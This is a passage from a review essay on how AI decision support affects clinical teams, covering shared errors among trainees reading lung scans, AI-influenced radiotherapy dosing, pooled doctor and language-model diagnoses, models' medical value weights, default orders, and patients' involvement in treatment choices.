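Treating similar patients alike is often an improvement. For more than fifty years, patients with the same condition have received very different care depending on which clinician they saw, according to a review by Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026). Doctors call such differences unwarranted variation when the patient's needs and wishes do not explain them. Software seemed to offer a remedy because an algorithm would give the same answer every time. Codifying decisions in software also makes it easier for other clinicians to understand and continue a patient's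 care, as *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams* (2026) points out.

More agreement about a patient could be good or bad, because doctors can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose three doctors each read the same ten scans. Working alone, each misreads three, and no two misread the same scan, so one doctor dissents on nine scans but the majority is right on all ten. When they use the same AI, each misreads only two scans, but they all misread the same two. Each doctor is now more accurate and all three agree on every scan, but the majority is wrong on two.

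To detect such shared errors, researchers have to know the right answer to each case and which doctors got it wrong.

### Lung scans and computed committees

He and colleagues, whose definition of the dependence penalty appears in the theory section, had both kinds of information. They ran two field experiments at a large teaching hospital in China with 576 medical trainees, who were about 23 years old on average and new to reading scans.

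In the first experiment, 336 trainees attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. Each trainee then judged whether the nodules in 30 chest CT scans were benign or malignant. Laboratory analysis after surgery had confirmed that half of the nodules were malignant. The other half had not changed significantly in three years.

The researchers randomly assigned the trainees to four groups of 84. One group used AI during the workshop, one while reading the 30 scans, one at both stages and one at neither. The AI outlined the nodule, estimated the probability that it was malignant and listed seven features, such as its volume and density. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. The researchers warned trainees who used it that it could be wrong.

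To measure shared errors, He and colleagues calculated a common error index. For each scan that a trainee misread, they counted how many others in the group also misread it, then averaged these counts for each trainee. For example, if a trainee misread two scans, and five others misread the first and six misread the second, the trainee would score 5.5. The group's index is the average of its members' scores.

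They also had a computer form every possible committee of three trainees within each group and take each committee's majority answer on each scan. The committee members never met.

| AI assistance | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Committee accuracy if errors were independent | Dependence penalty | Common error index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points | 47.15 |
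| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points | 41.30 |
| Reading scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points | 25.70 |
| Workshop and reading scans | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points | 21.24 |

Trainees who saw the AI's answers while reading the scans made fewer errors in common, contrary to concerns about convergence. Voting also raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups that had the AI while reading, but by less than three points in the group without AI.

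Part of the fall in the index simply reflects fewer mistakes, because a trainee who errs has less company when everyone errs less. The index can be adjusted for this. When a trainee without AI misread a scan, an average of 47 of the other 83 (57%) misread it too, although trainees got only 32% of all answers wrong. Their mistakes therefore clustered on particular scans. With AI during reading only, the two figures were much closer, at 31% and 25%. If s is the share of others who made the same mistake and q is the overall error rate, the correlation between two trainees' errors is roughly

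γ = (s − q) / (1 − q).

This gives 0.36 without AI and 0.09 with AI during reading (the author's calculation). By the formula for effective group size in the theory section, three trainees without AI were equivalent to about 1.7 independent trainees, and three with AI to about 2.6. Most of the improvement in the index therefore remains after adjusting for the smaller number of mistakes.

Using AI only in the workshop lowered the index a little but slightly raised the dependence penalty. If errors were independent, the trainees' better individual accuracy should have added about four points to their committees' accuracy, but it added less than three. The rise in the penalty may not be reliable, because He and colleagues tested it by comparing 5,000 simulated sets of committees, all made up of the same trainees reading the same 30 scans. With enough simulations, almost any difference becomes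 statistically significant.

### Why the trainees' errors became less alike

The trainees made the same mistakes even without AI. Committees without AI called 41.5% of the benign nodules malignant, presumably because some benign nodules look suspicious to most beginners. An AI that recognises these nodules corrects these shared mistakes, and the mistakes that remain are less often shared.

In the theory section's example, the three clinicians' errors were independent until they saw the AI's answer, so copying it could only make their errors more alike. Copying a 70% accurate AI raised the correlation between their errors to 0.36, the same as between these trainees' errors without AI. Whether a shared suggestion makes errors more or less alike therefore depends partly on how alike they already were.

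It also depends on how often people follow the suggestion when it is wrong. Trainees who had AI only while reading were right about 77% of the time when the AI was right and 67% when it was wrong. If they copied the AI at a constant rate, that gap of about ten points means they copied it in only about one case in ten. The three clinicians copied theirs in six cases out of ten. By the same calculation, the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier also copied theirs in about six cases out of ten, since their accuracy was about 60 points lower when the suggestion was wrong.

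Those radiologists had first seen a run of correct suggestions, whereas the Chinese trainees were warned that the AI could be wrong, and the most successful participants could win a cash prize. These differences may explain why the trainees relied on it less. However, the AI misread only five scans, and those might have been easy for people. The published comparison covers only the groups that saw the AI's answers, so it doesn't show whether trainees would have done even better on those scans without them.

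Trainees who had AI both while reading and in the workshop accepted more of its correct classifications than those who had it only while reading (about 85% compared with 77%). They were no better at rejecting its wrong classifications, as both groups rejected about two-thirds of them.

He and colleagues think the timing of AI assistance affects how people learn. In the workshop, everyone sees the same annotated examples and may learn the same way of reading a scan. While reading new scans, each trainee can compare the AI's answer with their own and develop a more individual approach. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not observe the trainees' reasoning, but their second experiment is consistent with it.

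In that experiment, 240 new trainees also read 30 scans. One group had the AI for the first 15 scans only. Another had it only in the workshop, where it showed the nodule and the probability of malignancy but not the seven features. A third never had it. The researchers compared the groups on the last 15 scans, which everyone read without AI.

| Earlier AI assistance | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Dependence penalty | Common error index |
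|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 82.1% | 5.2 points | 31.90 |
| First 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 2.6 points | 18.36 |
| Workshop, with less information | 82.4% | 86.1% | 5.8 points | 29.42 |

Nobody saw the AI's answers to the last 15 scans, so copying cannot explain these results. Trainees who had used the AI on the earlier scans had become more accurate. The correlation between their errors was about 0.12, compared with 0.23 for those who had never used it (the author's calculation) and 0.24 for the workshop group. AI can therefore make people's judgements more accurate without making their errors more alike, at least over a short period.

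In the first experiment, however, committees whose members had AI only while reading missed more cancers than committees without AI (21.6% versus 17.5%), a serious problem that accuracy and the common error index do not show. All of their gain in accuracy came from wrongly calling far fewer benign nodules malignant (13.2% versus 41.5%). Only the committees with AI at both stages missed fewer cancers than those without AI (9.1%).

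It is unclear whether experienced doctors would respond the same way. Of 11 studies on this question in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, four found that experts followed AI less often than novices and seven found no clear relationship. Experts may also make fewer mistakes in common before they see an AI's answer, which would leave less for it to correct.

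He and colleagues recommend that tumour boards use AI in ways that keep members' errors diverse, but diverse opinions help a team only if members voice them. The study's committees could only vote, whereas in a real meeting one person who is right might persuade two who are wrong, or give way to them.

### Radiotherapy doses without a known right answer

In a study of radiotherapy, experienced doctors' decisions became more alike, but nobody could tell whether they were better. For *Intricacies of Human-AI Interaction in Dynamic Decision-Making for Precision Oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2024) recruited 13 radiation oncologists and residents from two American institutions. The doctors reviewed past patients who were partway through treatment for lung or liver cancer, and chose the dose for each remaining session. They made 72 decisions for each cancer, and four of them assessed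 both cancers.

The doctors first chose a dose alone. They then saw an AI's recommended dose, a graph of how different doses would affect tumour control and the risk of damage to healthy tissue, and the uncertainty of these estimates. After this they could revise their choice.

The doctors changed the dose in 57% of the lung cancer decisions and 47% of the liver cancer decisions. Some were much more willing to change than others. Two of the nine who assessed lung cancer never changed a dose, while at least one changed every dose. Agreement between the doctors increased, although most tests found no significant change in the average dose. This would happen if doctors who had chosen high doses lowered them and those who had chosen low doses raised them.

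Doctors tended to change their dose more when their first dose was further from the AI's recommendation (correlations of 0.53 for lung cancer and 0.60 for liver cancer). This suggests that the AI drew doctors towards its answer, but the correlation probably exaggerates its influence. An unusually high first dose was likely to be above the AI's recommendation, and the doctor might have lowered it on reflection anyway. A group that reconsidered its doses without AI would have helped to separate these effects.

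The greater agreement could be good or bad for patients. Each past patient had received only one course of treatment, so nobody knew how they would have fared with a different dose. Niraula and colleagues therefore could not count errors, including shared ones. The doctors also tended to be more confident when they chose doses close to standard practice, which was already making their choices more alike before the AI did.

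### Pooling the answers of doctors and language models

Keeping doctors' answers separate from an AI's can be valuable because the two make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) measured this with 2,133 written cases and 40,762 diagnoses by doctors, all from the app Human Dx. The researchers had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnose the same cases. A computer then combined the doctors' and models' ranked lists of diagnoses. The doctors did not discuss the cases or see the models' answers.

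Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor, but adding a single doctor's list improved every model's results. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In the cases a model missed, an individual doctor listed the correct diagnosis 30% to 38% of the time, and the combined list of five doctors included it 55% to 65% of the time.

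The models were less likely to list the correct diagnosis when a group of doctors had missed it. Groups of five doctors missed it in 22% of cases, and a model listed it in only 17% to 32% of those. Still, adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors improved accuracy more than adding another doctor did.

Two models were more likely to agree with each other than with a doctor, especially when both were wrong. This fits the theory section's point that consulting a second AI may add little.

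Diagnosis also differs from the yes-or-no questions in He and colleagues' experiments because it has many more possible wrong answers. The medical vocabulary the researchers used to match diagnoses contains more than 83,000 disorders. People who misdiagnose a patient independently will often name different diseases, so the right diagnosis can be the most common answer even if few people name it. A shared suggestion could remove this advantage by offering everyone the same wrong disease.

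These were older models, and current ones miss fewer diagnoses, so doctors would now have fewer model errors to correct. Human Dx also selects its cases, partly for their educational value, and the researchers think combining answers would help less in ordinary practice. In the next experiment they propose, a doctor would see the combined list before making the final diagnosis. A doctor who simply accepted the list would add no further knowledge to it.

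### Different values, but one model at a time

Doctors can also disagree without anyone making an error, because many treatment decisions depend on values. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) compared the values of 12 language models with those of 25 US physicians. They wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of a language model, and physicians reviewed each one. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options, such as keeping a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will or discharging them.

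Each option promoted, violated or left unaffected four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public good fairly). The researchers scored these effects as +1, −1 and 0. For each value, they subtracted the second option's score from the first's to get a difference, Δ. They then found the weights w that best explained each physician's or model's choices:

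ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option. A large weight for autonomy, for example, means someone tends to choose the option that respects the patient's wishes, even at the expense of other values. The researchers converted the weights into percentages and compared these profiles using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical profiles and rises the more they differ.

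The mean divergence was 0.0998 between pairs of models (95% confidence interval 0.0577 to 0.1464) and 0.1135 between pairs of physicians (0.0860 to 0.1415). The difference was not significant, so there is no sign that the models were more uniform than the physicians, although a moderate difference in either direction remains possible. Each physician answered each case once while each model answered ten times, so chance probably affected the physicians' profiles more and may have somewhat inflated their divergence.

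This result weakens the argument that the industry has an algorithmic monoculture of values. But a hospital team usually works with one model, and each model was very consistent. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Physicians often disagreed about these dilemmas, and in 24 of the 50, neither option won more than 70% of their votes. Models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most.

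Chandak and colleagues call the risk of relying on one such system a "deployment monoculture". Four models gave autonomy a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. If a hospital used one of these models in its cancer meetings, the team would repeatedly get recommendations that gave little weight to patients' wishes. The weights are uncertain, because they changed when other physicians judged which values each option promoted. With the new judgements, only two of the 12 models kept their original ranking of the four values.

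A model's explanation may help the team more than its recommendation. The explanations covered most of the relevant values on both sides of a dilemma, although they gave more space to the side the model recommended. A team could use such an explanation to check whether it had overlooked an objection. The study did not test this use, or whether physicians changed their own choices after reading a model's answer.

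Values also complicate efforts to reduce unwarranted variation in care. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives did. A widely used model could reduce these differences by replacing many local beliefs with the priorities built into it. Care would be more uniform but not necessarily closer to what patients want.

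### Standard orders and the spread of care

Hospitals can make care more uniform without a language model by giving all doctors the same default orders, order sets or recommended doses. The earlier examples showed that these can make doctors' orders more alike, but most did not show whether patients did better. In the Michigan study of tonsil surgery, which did look at patients, pain control did not change.

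In fertility treatment, doctors vary widely in how they choose the first dose of a hormone that stimulates the ovaries. *Real-world implementation of AI-assisted starting gonadotropin dosing in routine ovarian stimulation* (2026) compared patients whose doctors used software to choose this dose with patients whose doctors did not. Doses varied much less in the software group, but there was no detectable difference in live births.

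The software may still have affected births. The doctors in the two groups differed in experience, and the researchers could not separate the effect of experience from that of the software. The study was also too small to rule out an important benefit or harm. If some of the original variation reflected real differences between patients, narrowing it might have helped some patients and harmed others.

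Software can also reduce variation by bringing high and low figures closer to the average. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) cites a study at five centres of decision support for ordering CT scans. Doctors who had ordered many scans reduced their use by 6% to 10%, while those who had ordered few increased theirs slightly. Some of this might have happened without the software, because unusually high or low figures tend to be followed by ones closer to average. A randomised trial in Calgary found no significant effect on CT use (odds ratio 0.93, p = 0.31).

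When doctors who order few scans start ordering more, this is an improvement if they had been missing disease, but the extra scans are unnecessary if they had been choosing patients well. To tell which, researchers need to know what the extra scans found and what happened to patients who were not scanned, not just how much doctors differ in the number of scans they order.

### When a default order adds to the conversation

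A standard order can save a doctor from consulting a colleague, as some of the Michigan surgeons said, but it can also create work for colleagues when it is wrong for the patient. Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, held focus groups with 16 pharmacists and 11 physicians at two hospital trusts, in Birmingham and London. The participants worked together on wards, so their accounts concern actual communication between colleagues.

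When a doctor chose a drug, the computer proposed a complete order, including the usual dose. Doctors sometimes accepted the order by mistake, and a pharmacist then had to ask them to correct it. One Birmingham physician estimated that "easily 30–40%" of pharmacists' notes concerned doses that differed from the standard one, although nobody counted the notes.

The problem was particularly common on admissions wards, where doctors need to record the drugs that patients already take at home and the usual dose may differ from the patient's own. Participants gave the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. A pharmacist also described doctors who kept the first type of inhaler on an alphabetical list when the patient needed another.

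These mistakes recurred across many patients, whereas the trainees' errors were shared by several clinicians judging one patient. That made the mistakes easier to predict. Pharmacists and physicians could both name the drugs most often involved, so a hospital could prevent some of the mistakes for everyone by changing a default. The doctors' individual slips would be harder to prevent but less likely to affect so many patients in the same way.

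Defaults caused only part of the extra communication. Pharmacists had corrected small errors themselves on paper charts, but the electronic systems required prescribing rights to do this. Physicians also asked pharmacists how to enter complicated prescriptions. Because the electronic systems also prevented some kinds of error, their overall effect on pharmacists' work is uncertain.

More communication did not always mean more deliberation. In Birmingham, pharmacists could attach a message to a prescription instead of interrupting the physician, but the physician could not reply in the same way. The London system had no such messages, so pharmacists raised their requests in person. Pontefract and colleagues think this gave the two professions more opportunity to discuss a decision. Participants at both hospitals valued talking face to face.

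Defaults also meant that a physician who found a pharmacist's query could not always tell whether another doctor had chosen the dose deliberately or accepted the default by accident. One physician described searching the notes for a reason, finding none and changing the prescription, assuming it was a mistake. Doctors covering nights or weekends sometimes left such queries for the patient's usual team because they did not know the patient well enough to decide. Intensive care pharmacists in London, whose system held both the notes and the prescriptions, did not report this problem.

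The pharmacists could catch these errors because their job included finding out what each patient was already taking and comparing it with the prescription. The default did not include that information. A colleague who checked the order only against the standard dose would have found nothing wrong.

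## Decisions shared with the patient

In shared decision-making, a clinician and a patient choose a treatment together. The clinician explains the options and the evidence, and the patient explains which outcomes matter most to them. Two patients with the same cancer may therefore be right to choose different treatments. A ranked list of treatments can leave out these preferences, just as a default order can leave out medications a patient already takes.

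Cancer teams often agree on a recommendation before the patient has heard the options. If software has ranked the treatments by then, the ranking may have settled a question of values that only the patient can answer. The evidence on this comes from patients, members of the public and individual clinicians, not from team discussions.

### What a ranking by survival assumes

Watson for Oncology, the IBM system whose agreement with cancer teams varied widely, ranked treatments using statistics on disease-free survival. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) objected that ranking treatments this way means assuming that every patient mainly wants to live longer.

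Suppose a patient with advanced cancer can choose among three treatments, with these invented figures:

| Treatment | Expected survival | Months with severe side effects | Months without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 months | 12 | 12 |
| B | 18 months | 2 | 16 |
| C | 17 months | 5 | 12 |

A medically correct list can put treatment A first if it is ordered by survival, or treatment B first if it is ordered by months without severe side effects.

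The treatments can be compared by counting a month without severe side effects as 1 and a month with them as w. A is then worth 12 + 12w, B is worth 16 + 2w and C is worth 12 + 5w. Ranking by survival sets w at 1, which treats a month with severe side effects as being as good as a month without them. A is better than B only if w is above 0.4. A parent who wants as much time as possible with young children might put w at 0.8 and choose A, while someone who has watched a relative go through harsh chemotherapy might put it at 0.2 and choose B.

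McDougall's second concern is that the list hides this choice. Doctor and patient may think the computer has worked out the right answer, when it has only applied one set of priorities. They can still discuss the patient's wishes afterwards, but she argues that those wishes should shape the ranking itself. A patient who would prefer B has to argue for the second item on the list. If the software gave only one recommendation, which McDougall considers worse, B might never come up.

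She proposes "value-flexible" software, which would change its ranking to suit each patient. If the patient's answers implied a w of 0.2, B would move to the top. She also thinks such software could improve on ordinary consultations by prompting doctors and patients to discuss what the treatment is for.

Watson's list of treatments was based on disease-free survival, which measures how long patients live without the cancer coming back. A treatment can delay a cancer's return without lengthening life, so even a patient who only wanted to live longer might have needed a different list.

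### Doctors rank treatments too

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied that doctors already present patients with ranked options and bring in the patient's values only at that point, so if this is wrong, the problem predates Watson. McDougall agrees that many consultations fall short of the ideal, so the two disagree more about what software adds than about current practice.

Software could make the problem harder to notice. A patient who sees two oncologists may learn from their different rankings that the choice depends on priorities, but if both use the same system, it would give them the same ranking. Some language models also give patients' wishes much less weight than physicians do, as the comparison of their values showed.

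Di Nucci also distinguishes advice from decisions. Watson only advised, and the doctor and patient still decided. However, in a later chapter, *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela describe a continuum between the two. They point out that Watson supports a decision partly by producing its own list of preferred treatments. Doctors can give that list very little weight or let it determine the treatment. The distinction therefore protects patients only if doctors regularly look beyond the top of the list.

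His most hopeful reply is that software could take account of patients' values better than overworked oncologists can. But he ends by warning that including the patient's point of view might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This worry is reasonable for software that blends survival, side effects and preferences into one score, but it is less of a problem if the software shows separate rankings by survival and side effects, with the estimates behind each. Everyone then sees the same medical evidence, and the patient can see why the order changes. However, several rankings take longer to discuss, and some of the physicians in the sepsis experiment found conflicting suggestions frustrating.

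McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she sees both risks and opportunities in systems like Watson. She and Di Nucci both want software that can accommodate different patients. Her objection still applies to any system that cannot yet do this.

### Priorities without scores

Value-flexible software needs a patient's values as input, but patients may not be able to express them as numbers. Sengupta and Panda (2026), in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, argue that in many clinical trade-offs the options can only be ranked. A patient may know that avoiding a stroke matters more than avoiding a daily pill, but not how many times more. Any numbers that preserve the order represent this preference equally well, so the size of the difference between them has no meaning.

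In the cancer example, a patient can easily say that a month without severe side effects is better than a month with them, so w is below 1, but it could be 0.5 or 0.3. At 0.5, A is ahead by 18 to 17. At 0.3, B is ahead by 16.6 to 15.6. Software that gives each treatment a single score has to use an assumed value of w.

Sengupta and Panda use a simple formula to show how often such guesses go wrong. If the better option is ahead by Δ, and errors in estimating that lead follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

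probability of recommending the wrong option = Φ(−Δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the patient's true w is 0.5, so A leads by one point. If estimates of w have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the estimated lead is two points. The software would then wrongly recommend B about 31% of the time, even with perfect medical predictions.

They suggest that software should first remove options that are clearly worse, then treat very small differences as ties, and finally show the remaining options with the preference that decides between them. In the example, the software removes C first, because B offers both a longer life and fewer months of severe side effects than C. The patient then learns, without anyone having to estimate w, that A suits someone who cares most about living longer and B suits someone who cares most about avoiding side effects.

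Their own example shows that this approach can also make value judgements on the patient's behalf. A patient with severe psoriasis, a skin disease, has a low income and a history of alcoholism. The software removes the drugs the patient cannot afford, then removes methotrexate, which can damage the liver, because a drug in a lower risk category is available. Under the rule as written, any affordable drug in a lower risk category eliminates all the riskier ones, however much better they work. A patient who would accept more risk for clearer skin would never see those drugs. McDougall's objection applies here too, since the software puts safety first. It would be safer for the software to remove only the options that are unavailable, unacceptably dangerous or worse in every way that matters to the patient.

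### A useful prompt or pressure to conform

In early 2024, Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues interviewed 18 patients in the English West Midlands who each had at least two long-term conditions (*Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, 2026). The patients looked at a mock-up of a tool that helped a fictional patient and her doctor choose an antidepressant. The tool showed how each drug might affect her depression, her other conditions and measurements such as blood pressure.

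Some patients thought the tool would remind doctors of something they had forgotten, such as a patient's kidneys. Others worried that doctors would rely on it too much or feel obliged to follow it. One man asked whether the doctor would be under pressure "to conform to the given algorithm". The mock-up compared drugs on several outcomes, as a value-flexible tool might, so such a display may not be enough to reassure patients that the doctor is free to disagree with it.

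Patients also differed in how much say they wanted. One would leave a rash entirely to the doctor but would want to consider all the implications of a knee replacement. Many doubted that a GP appointment of about ten minutes was long enough to go through the results, and some suggested sending patients the results in advance. The patients were describing what they expected of a tool they had never used. All of them had taken part in an earlier interview about AI, so they may have been unusually interested in it.

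Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, report on the Shared CAIRE project, in which 21 British clinicians held mock consultations with actors. The clinicians had to decide whether to move a patient to insulin or whether to advise a caesarean section. Each worked through three cases with three of six decision-support arrangements, which ranged from no AI to an AI that had already talked to the patient. The researchers had written the AI's output in advance and made some of its recommendations conflict with clinical guidance.

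Clinicians generally preferred a screen that gave them relevant facts, such as the risk of the womb rupturing, without a recommendation. This was partly because recommendations could overlook what mattered to the patient. One clinician complained that the AI had not considered a woman's trauma from her previous birth. Lawton and colleagues therefore recommend that AI tools provide only information, at least until product liability law changes. But the clinicians also worried about legal blame, and the project did not measure whether patients made choices that suited them better.

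Leaving out the AI's recommendation did not guarantee a real conversation. One doctor described acting as "a vessel to communicate the facts" in two consultations, including one without a recommendation. Another saw a pregnant patient after the AI had recommended insulin, against clinical guidance. The doctor said it felt as if the decision "had already been made", and that the job could have been harder if the patient had arrived expecting insulin. Some of the English patients suggested sending out an AI's results in advance, which would give patients time to think but could also lead them to expect a particular treatment.

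Actors reported that the doctor had not told them about the AI in 41 of 53 consultations (77%). The 53 seem to include some consultations without AI, so the share among those that used it is probably lower. One actor wondered, "What wasn't I told?", but most did not mind.

### Trials that measured patients' involvement

Researchers often measure patients' involvement in decisions with a questionnaire called CollaboRATE. *Unravelling complex relationships between health literacy and shared decision-making* describes its three questions: how well staff explained the patient's health issue, how much they listened to the patient's preferences, and how well they included those preferences in deciding what to do next. Patients rate each from 0 to 9. Because ratings tend to be high, researchers often count how many patients give 9 for all three.

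*Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (2026) used CollaboRATE in kidney transplant care and found that AI predictions had no effect on patients' ratings. The mean was already 7.83 at the start of the trial, which left little room for improvement. However, only 28.1% of ratings had the top score on all three questions, and that share did not change significantly either. The two groups also gave similar answers about whether anyone had asked how much they wanted to participate (mean 3.84 with AI and 4.02 without) and whether they had enough time to decide (4.33 and 4.38). A risk prediction does not in itself lead anyone to ask patients what they want, so it is not surprising that they felt no more involved.

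A tool designed for patients had a better result. In *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 129 people considering knee replacement for osteoarthritis to either an AI decision aid or educational material alone. The aid significantly improved decision quality, shared decision-making, patient satisfaction and knee function.

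It is unclear how much of this benefit came from the AI. In *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, a later trial at a US clinic, the aid combined education, questions about the patient's preferences and personalized predictions of benefits and risks. The control group again received only education, so the aid might do better because it asks about preferences, even if the predictions add nothing. A fairer test would compare the AI aid with an ordinary decision aid, such as the one Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026) studied with Danish surgeons in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*.

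Questionnaires about involvement may also miss the problem McDougall describes. A patient can feel that the doctor explained everything and listened well without knowing that software had ranked the treatments by survival. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest measuring value congruence, or how well a choice fits what matters to the patient. For example, researchers could ask patients about their priorities before anyone sees a ranking, then check whether those who most want to avoid side effects choose B as often with the software as without it.

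### When a doctor recommends less than the AI

Patients can also influence how freely doctors disagree with software. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Each person read one of four randomly assigned versions of the results.

In three versions, the radiologist reported a 7-millimetre nodule with a 1% to 2% risk of cancer and recommended another scan in six months. The first of these included an AI result that matched the radiologist's, the second had no AI, and in the third the AI reported a 9-millimetre nodule with a 5% to 15% risk and recommended a more detailed scan immediately. In the fourth version, the radiologist recommended the immediate scan and the AI recommended waiting.

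| Version | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | Chose the scan the radiologist recommended | Rating of the radiologist (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.57 | 63.0% | 7.45 |
| AI agreed | 4.55 | 63.3% | 7.55 |
| Radiologist recommended more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 64.5% | 7.58 |
| Radiologist recommended less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 47.9% | 6.82 |

People were significantly less satisfied with the radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI did, even though the radiologist working without AI had given the same advice. On average, they were not less satisfied with radiologists who recommended more testing than the AI did, but their agreement with the extra testing varied with how much medical care they generally want. Compared with people with no strong leaning, those who want as much care as possible agreed more, and those who prefer to do only what is necessary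 agreed less.

The penalty does not necessarily mean that people trusted the AI too much. They had learned that a second reader saw a higher risk of cancer, which can be a sensible reason to want another scan. Madanay and colleagues did not include a version in which a second radiologist raised the alarm, so people may have been reacting to the second opinion rather than to the AI. The study also had no version in which a radiologist working alone recommended the immediate scan. If people would have rated that radiologist even higher, then they also penalized radiologists for recommending more testing than the AI did. The participants were imagining a scan, whereas real patients may know their doctor or have a better sense of their own risk.

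If real patients react in the same way, radiologists would correct the AI's missed cancers more readily than its false alarms. A radiologist who overrules what seems to be a false alarm risks losing the patient's confidence, and if cancer appears later, the record will show that the AI gave a warning. A radiologist who thinks the AI has missed something can order more tests with less to fear. If radiologists deferred to the AI on 100 nodules that each had a 1% to 2% risk of cancer, 98 or 99 people without cancer would have an extra scan.

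Madanay and colleagues suggest that clinicians may feel compelled to agree with the AI, but they did not test this. The clinicians in the Shared CAIRE project had a related concern, as all of them expected to be liable if a patient was harmed. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, note that one approach to disagreements between clinicians and AI is to ask when clinicians are justified in deferring. Fear of a patient's reaction could make a doctor defer even when the doctor is right. In a team, this fear could also discourage a radiologist from questioning the AI's reading, particularly if a colleague will have to explain the disagreement to the patient.

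Doctors could avoid some of this pressure by not mentioning the AI. Lawton and colleagues would generally leave that to the clinician's discretion, partly because a disagreement between the clinician and the AI might worry the patient. But a patient who does not know about the AI cannot ask how it ranked the treatments. As a compromise, doctors could tell patients about the AI and its estimates without giving its recommendation separately, but Madanay and colleagues did not test whether people would then judge the radiologist less harshly.

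## Safeguards for the team's independent judgement

To protect members' independent judgement, a team can change when they see an AI's recommendation, how the screen presents it, who argues against it, and how members challenge it or record their objections. Telling patients less about the recommendation does not protect the judgement of colleagues who have already read it. The table shows who took part in tests of each idea. A dash means none of the studies below tested it.

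| Safeguard | Clinicians | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Members record an opinion first | Physicians working alone | Small groups of teachers |
| The output appears late | Trauma clinicians working alone, one cancer team | Lay people working alone |
| The output appears only on disagreement | – | – |
| Options appear unranked or in varying order | – | – |
| A person or an AI argues the opposing case | – | Online groups, individuals |
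| Teams train to challenge the software | – | – |
| The team logs dissent and overrides | – | – |

Only the cancer team was discussing its own patients, and that study had no comparison group.

### Writing opinions down first

The nominal group technique structures small meetings so that members think alone before they talk. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Competent but Rigid*, used it in ten groups, each made up of two English teachers and an AI with an equal vote, to rank three student essays. The teachers spent 15 minutes scoring the essays in silence. The members then presented their rankings, including the AI's, in random order and questioned each other for another 15 minutes. Finally, each member voted separately and the majority decided.

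The random order keeps the AI from always speaking first, and the separate vote lets a quiet member disagree without an argument. The study explored how people work with such an AI, and every group used the procedure, so the results can't show whether it improved the groups' rankings.

Everett and colleagues tested the same idea with physicians working alone and found no clear difference between answering before and after seeing the AI's answer. A team has more to gain because it can combine its members' opinions, which raised accuracy from 80.6% to 84.7% in the theory section's example. But a team that collects opinions and then adopts the AI's answer gets none of this benefit.

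The main drawback is the time required. If 11 members each spent two minutes on each of 20 patients before a meeting, they would use more than seven hours of staff time. Writing one line per patient during the meeting might take 20 seconds each time, adding just under seven minutes. But by then members would have heard a colleague present the case. A quicker compromise is to ask only two or three relevant specialists, and only about patients for whom the guidelines leave a real choice.

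Votes alone do not reveal a fact that only one member knows. A form could ask each member for a recommendation and for any important information missing from the patient's file. A nurse who spoke to the patient last week would then have a reason to report what the patient said, whichever treatment the nurse preferred.

### Showing the output late, or only on disagreement

A team can also decide together before looking at the software's answer. The German head and neck cancer team did this and changed one of its 17 decisions. In the trauma experiment, however, many clinicians had moved on before the recommendation appeared, and most who saw a correct one kept their wrong answer. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar methods, including software that deliberately makes users wait. These methods reduce reliance on AI but can also lead people to ignore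 good advice.

To save time, the software could alert the team only when its answer differs from theirs. In the three-clinician example, the clinicians' majority is right 78.4% of the time without AI, and the AI is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 33% of cases (0.784 × 0.2 + 0.216 × 0.8). In those cases the team is right 48% of the time and the AI 52%, so an alert is a good reason for the team to review its decision, though it gives little indication of which answer is right.

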